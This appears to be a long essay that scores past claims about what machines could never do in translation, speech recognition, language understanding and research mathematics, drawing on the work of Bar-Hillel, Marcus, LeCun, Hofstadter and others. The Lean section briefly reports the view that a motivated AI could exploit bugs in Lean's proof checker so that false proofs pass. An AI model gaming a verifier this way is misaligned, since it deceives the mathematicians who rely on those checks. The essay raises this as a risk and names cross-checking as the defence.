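In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition research in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. Liberman quotes much of it in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a leading speech researcher. Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." His more useful complaint, about method, was that the work was "an experience, not an experiment". He said a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

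Pierce's technical argument resembled Bar-Hillel's. He held that people catch less of what others say than they think, and fill in the rest from what they know. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, retells one of his examples, a noisy train on which native English speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreign speakers cannot. Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says, was "simply impossible" unless it had the intelligence and language knowledge of a native speaker. In his abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in a history of the field, he wrote more mildly that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away".

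Accounts differ on how completely Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research. Furui writes that the letter halted the work until Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it several years later. IEEE Spectrum's *Sultan of Sound*, a profile of the Bell Labs engineer James Flanagan, describes him continuing with little support from his superiors. In 1992 AT&T put voice recognition into its telephone network. Liberman considers the letter's effect on the country as a whole even more devastating than ALPAC's. For about a decade, most American companies and universities either stayed out of the field or worked on narrow problems, such as recognizing a few isolated words from one speaker.

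These dismissals were not independent. Pierce was behind both ALPAC and the letter, and Oettinger had endorsed Bar-Hillel's argument before he joined the committee.

### From rules to statistics to neural networks

Early translation programs combined dictionaries with handwritten rules. A programmer could have added a rule that "pen" means a playpen if the text mentions a toy box. Bar-Hillel foresaw this and objected that such a rule would be useless on the next example.

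Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, and his colleagues treated a recording, and later a foreign sentence, as a garbled signal from which a program had to recover the original English sentence. Given a signal s, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest probability. By Bayes' rule, that is the e for which P(e) × P(s | e) is largest. P(e) is how likely someone is to say or write e, and P(s | e) is how likely e is to produce s. The program estimates both from examples.

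Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well as "recognize speech", but people say "recognize speech" 50 times as often. "Recognize speech" is then 25 times as likely to be what the speaker said. P(e), which measures how common each phrase is, lets a program make some of the guesses that Pierce thought only a knowledgeable listener could make.

Jelinek's group also answered Pierce's complaint about method. They tested competing programs on the same material, with a scoring rule fixed beforehand, so they could tell whether a change had helped. The US defense research agency DARPA adopted this practice in the mid-1980s. By 2010, Liberman wrote, many small improvements had made both speech recognition and machine translation "quite workable in many applications".

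Statistical translation systems still had trouble with Bar-Hillel's sentence because they mostly worked with short runs of words. A program that handles three words at a time processes "in the pen" without connecting "pen" to "box", so it tends to choose the more common meaning of "pen".

Neural networks removed this limit. A modern network represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts each list based on the other words in the passage. By the time it translates "pen", the numbers for that word reflect John and his toy box. The network must also have learned how these words relate. The neural translators of the late 2010s, which usually worked one sentence at a time, could still translate "pen" as the writing tool.

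Large language models learn by predicting words in enormous amounts of text. People write about lifting toddlers into playpens and putting pens in their pockets, and a model that picks up such regularities predicts better, without anyone telling it that toy boxes are larger than writing pens. Current models interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence as a playpen and can explain why. The sentence is famous, so a model might have memorized the answer, but current models also handle newly written sentences of the same kind.

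Speech recognition went through similar stages. Furui describes hand-made rules in the 1950s and 1960s, matching against stored recordings in the 1970s, statistical models from the 1980s, and deep neural networks after 2010. In about 1990, after twenty years in the field, he told an audience at his laboratory that machines would recognize speech as well as people in another twenty years. In 2015 he wrote that they were still far from it. The following year, researchers at Microsoft reported a system that made about as few mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations.

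### Hofstadter and Google Translate

Douglas Hofstadter, who had guessed wrong about chess, knew translation firsthand, having spent a year translating Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* into English verse. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), he tested the program on texts in several languages and found errors much like the one Bar-Hillel had described.

One test was about a couple who own "his car and her car" and other matching pairs. The French word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not with the owner. Google Translate produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. A person would add "à lui" and "à elle" to show whose car is whose.

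Another test used a memoir by the Chinese writer Yang Jiang. *South Study Walking* (Hofstadter, 2018), an excerpt from the same essay, takes its title from Google Translate's literal rendering of a phrase for a post at the imperial court. The characters for "walking" could also mean serving in an office. Google Translate did worse still on a German story. In *The Soggy Soup Maid*, from Teach You Backwards, Hofstadter called the result "barely comprehensible".

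Hofstadter blamed all this on a program that related words only to other words and never to ideas. When a friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem, he ventured that even vastly bigger databases "won't turn the trick". He rejected the view that machines can never understand meaning, since he considers the brain a machine. But he thought they would translate novels and jokes admirably only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he believed was "extremely far away". In a Q&A with Quartz, he said a computer could not translate literature at a human level without that kind of thinking.

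Two replies questioned Hofstadter's standard. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) objected that he was faulting the program for not translating as well as he did. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) accepted much of his criticism of the output but argued that a machine can translate well without working as a person does. Later progress has supported the second reply. Today's language models distinguish the two owners in the French sentence, recognize the Chinese court title, and turn ordinary German fiction into readable English. They learned to do this mainly by relating words to other words, using far more text than Google Translate had.

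Hofstadter's later essays reflect this change. In *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late* (The Atlantic, 2023), he wrote that anyone could now produce fluent passages in an unfamiliar language, although "egregious" blunders were still common. He called the results "slick but soulless". In *Why Learning a Language Still Matters* (2026), he described emails from Chinese readers in "flawless English", which amazed him until he realized they had used AI. This was close to an accidental blind test, but only of fluency, because he had no Chinese originals to check against. He now objects that such messages put a false front between people, an objection that would apply even if the translations were perfect.

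### Scoring the claims

By 2024, general-purpose language models had overtaken most specialized systems at WMT, the main annual machine translation competition. In 2025 the organizers chose harder texts because the old ones no longer separated the best systems well. Machine translation is still weaker for languages with little text to train on and for literary work that depends on style. Speech recognizers make more mistakes when people talk over one another, when the microphone is far away, and when the accent or language is rare in the training recordings.

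| Claim | Type | Confidence | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no imaginable program can choose the right "pen" | In-principle | High | None | Refuted |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic high-quality translation | Dated | High | "Foreseeable future" | Held |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962: machines will never approach qualified translators, even on scientific texts | In-principle | High | None | Refuted |
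| ALPAC, 1966: machine translation is very unlikely to arrive quickly | Dated | High | Loose | Held |
| Pierce, 1969: general-purpose speech recognition seems far away | Dated | Moderate | Loose | Held |
| Pierce, 1969: no general phonetic typewriter without a native speaker's intelligence | In-principle | High | None | Not scorable |
| Furui, about 1990: human-level speech recognition in twenty years | Forecast of success | Moderate | About 2010 | Missed |
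| Hofstadter, 2018: vastly bigger databases will not make translation essentially perfect | Method-bound | Moderate | None | Open |
| Hofstadter, 2018: admirable translation needs machines with ideas, emotions and experiences | In-principle | High | None | Not scorable |

The vague deadlines are easy to judge because the wait was so long. On any ordinary reading, the "foreseeable future" of 1960 had ended well before machines could translate general texts reliably without an editor. Pierce's claim about the typewriter is harder to judge because it depends on what "general" means. The Microsoft system is a counterexample if the word means transcribing ordinary conversation between strangers, since it did that without a native speaker's intelligence. The question is still open if "general" means keeping up with a native listener anywhere, including on Pierce's noisy train.

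Hofstadter's remark about databases remains unresolved because he was answering a friend who expected essentially perfect translation of anything, which nobody has achieved. However, most of the errors he offered as evidence are gone. He also wrote that he would "tip my hat and bow out" if a translation engine produced an artistic novel in English verse, in strict rhyming tetrameter and full of wit and feeling. That is much harder than translating the his-and-hers sentence, and judging how well a machine has done it will be partly a matter of taste.

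Bar-Hillel was right about practice for decades, and right that good translation requires knowledge of the world. As he had said, larger dictionaries and better grammar rules did not solve his problem. His mistake was in the fourth step, where he considered only two sources for the missing knowledge, the text being translated and an encyclopedia that people would have to supply. Language models acquired much of that knowledge from other texts, through the kind of statistical learning that he thought his colleagues overrated, much as AlphaGo had learned to judge positions from games.

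## Fluent language and common sense

Translation and transcription start from someone else's words, but in conversation a machine has to find its own. The French philosopher René Descartes claimed in *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that no machine could do this, and he gave two tests for telling a real person from a machine built to look like one.

The first test was speech. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words, and even cried out in pain when touched in a certain place, but not one that arranged words in different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test was action. He thought a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, revealing that it did not act from knowledge.

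Descartes used the same argument for both tests. He held that reason is an all-purpose instrument, while a mechanism needs a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it does, and that no machine could contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. In John Veitch's translation, he calls such a machine "morally impossible", which in his day meant too unlikely to take seriously, a slightly weaker claim than impossible.

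Descartes was right about machines that store a reply for each occasion. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, worked largely that way. If a user typed "wife", it replied with a question about relationships. Large language models use the same learned numbers to compute a reply to any remark, so they do not need a separate part for each one.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely available program to give relevant replies to nearly anything people typed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and say which was the person. When the program was GPT-4.5, told to play a character, they chose it as the person 73% of the time. Descartes had asked only for apt replies, so these programs refute his claim about speech. His claim about action is still open, because no machine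 copes with everything a person meets in life.

### The octopus and the bear

By 2020 the argument had moved from machines in general to one method, training a program to predict text. The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that this method cannot teach a program what words mean. Their paper won a prize at its conference, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, which traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

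In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) used "form" for the observable side of language, such as sounds, letters or bytes. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers can use them to convey, and understanding as getting from an expression to what the speaker is conveying. A program trained only on text gets many expressions but no examples of what speakers use them to convey, and Bender and Koller held that no amount of text makes up for this.

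Bender and Koller illustrated the point with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can manage small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail to help, because it cannot connect the words to sticks and bears.

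To see what a real program would do, they gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They tried again with a prompt in which a survival expert begins to give advice. The five completions included "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store" and an instruction for A to place the sticks over her head.

Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any program trained only to predict text. This is a method-bound dismissal that can be tested exactly, and GPT-3's results had already refuted it by the time of the conference in July 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May. It was a pure language model with more than a hundred times as many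 parameters as GPT-2, and it added two-digit numbers correctly every time when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

The bear example is harder to score. ChatGPT could give sensible advice about bears in 2022, but it was trained partly on people's ratings of its answers, and Bender and Koller had allowed that a program might learn some meaning from data that record whether communication succeeded. However, the ratings mainly made ChatGPT more helpful. Most of its information about bears came from training to predict text, and modern models trained only to predict text can also continue the survival expert's speech sensibly.

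Bender and Koller considered the objection that an octopus with enough text could keep passing as human forever. They replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is close to Descartes's argument about separate arrangements of parts, and both fail because a program that has learned general patterns can answer sentences it has never seen.

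### Marcus's everyday problems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 by typing the beginning of an everyday story and letting the model finish it. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in January 2020, he praised GPT-2's fluency but wrote that it had no idea what it was talking about. He regarded GPT-2 as a test of the theory that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, with almost nothing built in. He wrote that the theory had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

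In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020), Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reported similar failures by GPT-3. They wrote that more data makes a model more fluent but does not produce "trustworthy intelligence". OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave many of the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 (*My Bet*, 2022). The table shows some of the results.

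| Prompt | First result | Newer GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | GPT-2: five | Three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | GPT-2: 24 cookies | 4 |
| "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" | GPT-2: Creole | Greek |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving roughly | GPT-2: "6-8 drops of beer" | A third of a litre of water |
| You drink cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it | GPT-3: "You are now dead." | You take a sip to see if the taste has suffered |
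| A dining table is wider than the doorway | GPT-3: saw the door in half | Remove the table's legs |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but his bathing suit is clean | GPT-3: he wears it to court | He wears it, and prepares an excuse |
| Where are the clothes I left at the dry cleaner's? | GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes." | At the dry cleaner's |

Alexander counted five to seven successes by newer models on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half on six that the first GPT-3 had failed. He concluded that the failures Marcus pointed out tended to disappear within a year or two, but said this did not prove Marcus wrong about intelligence.

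In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) objected that someone who retests only failures can find improvement but never decline. They reran their whole collection and found much less progress. GPT-3 had succeeded on 71 of 157 tests in 2020 (45%), and the newer version succeeded on 40 of 80 (50%). The newer version went off topic less, but some of its answers were worse. For a problem in which two of six frogs leave a log and three others join, the old version correctly answered seven, while the new one answered five.

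Their objection is sound, because these programs pick words partly at random and the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If every prompt had an even chance of success on each try, retrying six failed prompts would produce four or more successes about a third of the time (22/64), even if the model had not improved. But the larger collection was skewed too. Marcus and Davis wrote in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) that they had designed the problems to be hard and had thrown out those that a game based on GPT-3 already handled. They called their own totals "essentially meaningless".

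The dispute about these prompts mattered less once OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that year that the new model solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

Marcus's 2020 articles mostly described existing programs rather than making forecasts. His March 2022 essay in Nautilus, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", came closer to a forecast. He suggested that larger models might be approaching diminishing returns, and that the gains from size had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The next month Google announced PaLM, a model three times the size of GPT-3, which did much better than smaller models on problems that take several steps. GPT-4 improved on that a year later. His claim about reasoning and common sense was therefore wrong,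 though he had hedged it.

Marcus did better with a narrower prediction. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, his reply to Alexander, he saw "zero qualitative change" from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures in reasoning about objects, time and causes. GPT-4 did make such mistakes, so this forecast held. It was also easier to satisfy than his earlier complaints, because a model can improve greatly and still make many mistakes.

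*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 LessWrong post, traces his lists of AI failures and criticizes him for replacing old failures with new ones. Marcus had already answered this charge by saying that the specific sentences never mattered, and that he and Davis had described the general weaknesses in a 2019 book before they had heard of GPT-2. He is right that a weakness can outlast every example of it, but his readers could judge the weaknesses only by his examples, which made the weaknesses look more permanent than they were.

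The psychologist Steven Pinker sided with Marcus in 2022. He doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the one before, and said nobody was using GPT-3 to write legal briefs except to show how well it could fake one. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. By then people were using language models for legal work, but the models were still unreliable in the way Marcus and Davis had complained about.

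### Whether the models had seen the answers

Later models may have been trained on Marcus's published problems and Bar-Hillel's sentence, and could have memorized the answers. Marcus complained in 2023 that nobody could explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data.

The economist Gary Smith made a stronger accusation in 2022, that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. When he first asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, it answered that there was nothing to worry about. Two months later it advised against it. Other answers seemed to improve overnight. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) repeated the accusation, but in a postscript Smith said he was mistaken. OpenAI had hired about 40 people to write and rank examples for training, but it denied that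 anyone edited the answers. Some of the overnight changes were probably random variation.

The ordinary way to check for memorization is to write new problems that require the same knowledge in different words. If a model scores 95% on the published problems and 60% on the new ones, it has probably memorized many answers, but if it scores 93% on the new ones, memorization explains very little. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had planted the answers. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reworded a couple of the problems, and GPT-4 did just as well. These checks were small and informal. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did a larger one, writing more than a thousand new arithmetic word problems to match a well-known public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading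 ones did about equally well on both.

The most informative variants change the correct answer. One version of Marcus and Davis's juice problem replaces the grape juice with bleach. At its most predictable setting, the first GPT-3 wrote that the bleach drinker went to the hospital, which is reasonable, but that the grape juice drinker died. Its answers apparently followed the shape of the story, in which somebody drinks a suspicious mixture, and depended little on what the mixture contained.

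Memorization can also cause failures. In an old riddle, a boy is injured and his father has just died, but a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. People later gave models a version that states that the surgeon is the boy's father, and several models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

### LeCun's table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. He believed that no text in the world explains this. LeCun helped to invent the neural networks that modern AI uses, so his mistake is better evidence about AI researchers than mistakes by linguists or psychologists.

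ChatGPT answered this question correctly within a year, and its first version had learned from text alone. LeCun was probably right that few people had written the fact down. But like Bar-Hillel, he overlooked how much a program can learn from passages that only imply a fact. Passages about trays of drinks, loaded carts, and plates on a table that gets bumped all imply this one.

LeCun made a broader argument in a second interview with Fridman in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), comparing what a language model reads with what a child sees. A large model is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, more than a person could read in 100,000 years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes per second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much data as the model.

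The comparison shows that text leaves out most of what people perceive, but not that common sense requires the missing part. Much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth acquire common sense too. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, a company that builds models for factories, robots and other physical systems. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that current AI falls short in these settings, and that real intelligence means solving new problems "you've not been trained to solve". Whether text alone could ever be enough is still an open question, and it may remain one because the leading models now also train on images and by trial and error.

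### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a 2022 essay for The Economist, describes how Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender tested GPT-3 with questions that have no answer. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave it as 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also dated the second transport of the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt to October 2016, and said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" because it was unaware of its own ignorance.

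He allowed that networks that also see, hear and act might one day recognize absurd questions. His main claim was that GPT-3 was not conscious. He guessed that machine consciousness was at least decades away but asked readers not to hold him to it.

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* soon challenged his claim about GPT-3's behavior by showing that the same model could flag such questions if the prompt gave it a way to do so, for example by answering "Yo be real". The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski used a similar prompt, which he later showed in a presentation to the National Academies. The prompt described a question-answering program that replies "Nonsense" to nonsense and gave an example of a normal question and answer. GPT-3 then answered "Nonsense" to the questions about the Channel and the bridge.

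A program that called everything nonsense would also pass this test, so a fair version also needs sensible questions. Even so, the replies exposed a weakness in Hofstadter's method. GPT-3 was continuing a text in which one person asks questions and another answers them, and in most such texts the questions make sense. A failure with one prompt is evidence only about what a model does by default, which can differ from what it is able to do. Marcus and Davis reasonably answered this kind of reply by saying that users cannot know in advance which wording will work. That matters a great deal for a model's reliability, but less for whether it has the ability. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* noted that ChatGPT later handled Hofstadter's examples correctly without special instructions, though it still often made things up.

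In 2023 Hofstadter publicly changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes parts of a video interview in which he describes his core beliefs collapsing. One reason was a series of AI successes he had not expected, from chess and Go to translation and conversation. Another was the design of language models. He had always thought that a mind needs loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, but signals pass through a language model's layers in one direction only. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network, and concluded, "That just shows that I'm naive."

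He may have conceded too much on loops. Signals pass through a language model in one direction as it produces each word (or piece of a word), but the word is then added to the text, and the model takes the longer text as input to choose the next. A reader made this point in the comments on the post.

Hofstadter's reversal was also less sudden than it looked. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, while people widely cited his public criticism of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also did not come to see chatbots as conscious. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* describes his skeptical reply to a reader who was sure they had seen signs of consciousness in one.

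### Chomsky on ChatGPT

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published the essay "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in The New York Times. Chomsky had long argued that children are born knowing the general form of human grammars. The essay held that programs without this knowledge learn only statistical patterns, and so cannot explain anything or tell the possible from the impossible.

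One example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people cannot reason with John. The essay suggested that a program might well take it to mean that John won't talk to anybody. The program would be reasoning from pairs like "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the shorter sentence means that John ate something. Anyone could test this guess, because ChatGPT had been available for free for three months, and readers who asked it about the sentence got the right interpretation.

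The essay also claimed that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues rewrote English text according to rules that no human language follows, such as scrambling the words of every sentence or placing a verb's ending a fixed number of words later, and trained small GPT-2-type models on each version. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the impossible languages, although the gap was small for some of the milder changes. The claim is therefore wrong for the models they tested, even though nobody had built a preference for human grammar into them.

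### Behavior and understanding

Most of these critics made claims about what a program can do, such as whether it can add three and five, and also claimed that the program does not understand what it writes. Anyone can check the first kind of claim by reading the output, but better output does not settle the second, which is about what produces the output. The philosopher John Searle explicitly separated the two in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rule book, and he argued that no understanding takes place.

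Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". But they set no limit on how sensitive the test may become, so any error supports their claim and no series of successes can count against it. They also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They wrote that if these programs matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

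Behavior is still relevant to whether a model understands language. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2's advice about bears was useless because the model did not know what the words meant. If bad advice was evidence against understanding, good advice must be at least some evidence for it. The critics may still be right, but they have lost much of their original evidence.

In work first published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The data did not indicate that there was a board, yet they could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. This is direct evidence that a program can learn a model of a small world by predicting sequences of symbols, which Marcus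 had doubted. Bender and Koller could accept the result, because they had already said that internal structure learned from form does not count as meaning unless it connects to something outside language. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define "meaning".

### How the claims came out

Current models answer all the problems quoted above correctly, in the original wording and in new versions. They still make mistakes that few people would make, but the gap has been closing fast. On SimpleBench, a 2024 set of trick questions about everyday situations, a small group of people averaged 84%. The best model scored about 42% at first, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% in late 2025. In February 2026 a new question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 meters away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Many of the models then in use recommended walking because the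 distance was short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

The table's fourth column names the first well-known model that did what the critic had ruled out. Bender and Koller, Marcus, Pinker and LeCun all relied on the premise that text contains too little information about the world, so their failures are not independent.

| Claim | Type | Confidence | First done by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
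| Descartes, 1637: no machine can give apt replies to whatever people say | In-principle | High | ChatGPT, 2022 | Refuted |
| Descartes, 1637: no machine can act sensibly in everything life brings | In-principle | High | Not done | Open |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no pure language model can add three and five | Method-bound | Moderate | GPT-3, 2020 | Refuted |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: training on form alone cannot teach meaning | Method-bound | High | No agreed test | Not scorable |
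| LeCun, January 2022: no text-trained model will learn that objects move with a pushed table | Method-bound | High | ChatGPT, 2022 | Refuted |
| Marcus, March 2022: larger models are near their limits in reasoning and common sense | Method-bound | Tentative | PaLM, 2022 | Refuted |
| Marcus, June 2022: GPT-4 will still fail often at everyday reasoning | Forecast about the next model | High | Not done by GPT-4 | Held |
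| Pinker, 2022: larger GPTs will repeat the blunders of earlier ones | Method-bound | Moderate | GPT-4, 2023 | Refuted for the published examples |
| Hofstadter, 2022: GPT-3 cannot tell that a question is nonsense | Claim about one model | High | GPT-3 with another prompt, 2022 | Refuted |
| Hofstadter, 2022: machine consciousness is at least decades away | Dated | Tentative | No agreed test | Not scorable |
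| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: a program may well misread "too stubborn to talk to" | Method-bound | Tentative | ChatGPT, by 2023 | Refuted |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: programs learn impossible languages as easily as real ones | Method-bound | High | Small GPT-2 models, 2024 | Refuted for those models |

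## Research mathematics

Forecasts about AI and mathematics are among the easiest to score, because whether a program has proved a theorem is not a question of definitions, as whether it understands a sentence partly is. The forecasts below date from 2023 to early 2026, and events have already overtaken most of them.

### What mathematicians expected

In October 2023, people were still arguing about whether language models could do arithmetic. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model that other researchers had trained on 50 million arithmetic examples but that still got many multiplications wrong. He wrote that 70% accuracy would be great for basketball free throws but not for multiplication. He was right about the errors. He also claimed that no amount of data would make such models truly understand multiplication, but he proposed no test of that understanding.

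In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (the most famous prize in mathematics), looked at some of the hardest and thought AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems meant only for top human experts, according to *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of a later set of unsolved problems. Epoch AI expected that AI systems would soon solve problems no human had solved.

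Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made the most detailed forecast in an interview with Epoch AI around the end of 2025. He predicted that in the next ten years AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Six were still open. He gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the best known of them, the Riemann hypothesis, within those ten years, and said that progress in AI had hardly changed his estimate.

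Litt had specific reasons. He thought the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or medium question at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The models were good at applying known techniques, but he had not seen one invent a technique, make an interesting new definition or build a theory. No model could do a task that takes a person six months. He also thought mathematicians learn about a new object by playing with it until they "make friends with it", which a model could not do without retraining. When he asked models for ideas about deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense.

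He did not dismiss AI entirely. In a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, he had offered three-to-one odds that by early 2030 no AI would be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal. The AI had to do this autonomously and repeatedly, for about $100,000 a paper or less. Those odds imply a 25% chance that an AI would succeed, which seemed a little low to him by the time of the interview. He thought AI would very likely have advantages over people in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years, and he admitted that his numbers rested "primarily" on "vibes".

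Early in 2026, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American for its article *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that AI's greatest impact on mathematics that year would come from everyday use by working mathematicians, "not by solving big open problems". None of Sutherland, Tao and Litt said that machines could never do original mathematics.

### The Leiden Declaration

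The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is easy to mistake for a dismissal because one of its recommendations is headed "Don't believe the hype". Sixteen scholars, most of them mathematicians, published it in June 2026. More than 130 people had signed it by the time it appeared, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. The number later passed 2,600.

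In the recommendation, the signatories tell policymakers that technology companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and urge governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. The rest of the declaration is mostly about conduct. The signatories object to models that use mathematicians' work without citing it, to companies that announce results without a paper, and to incentives that steer researchers toward whatever AI is good at. Their main claim about capability is about the present: AI can write wrong proofs that are hard to tell from right ones. They also accept that AI may already have opened a significant chapter in the history of mathematics.

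The declaration contains no capability forecast, so the results that came later in 2026 neither refute nor support it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes a complaint from a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, which followed OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." That complaint contains no forecast either.

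### What a Lean proof is

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a student, a professor or an AI wrote the proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user defines an even number as twice some whole number. Given a = 2k and b = 2m, the user supplies the number k + m and shows that a + b = 2(k + m). If the user supplies k + m + 1 instead, the kernel rejects the proof.

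Formal verification makes scoring unusually easy. A Lean proof either passes or fails, and anyone with a computer can run the check without trusting the author or following the argument. Human referees, by contrast, can take months or years over a long proof, and they may disagree.

People still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is worthless. Some of Lean's conventions can mislead a careless translator. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. If someone translates a conjecture without allowing for these conventions, the Lean version may have an easy proof that has nothing to do with the original question.

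The kernel can also contain bugs, and past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, on LessWrong, bets that within a year a false "proof" will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. According to Aaronson, as of November 20 nobody had needed to withdraw an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

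### From the Olympiad to open problems

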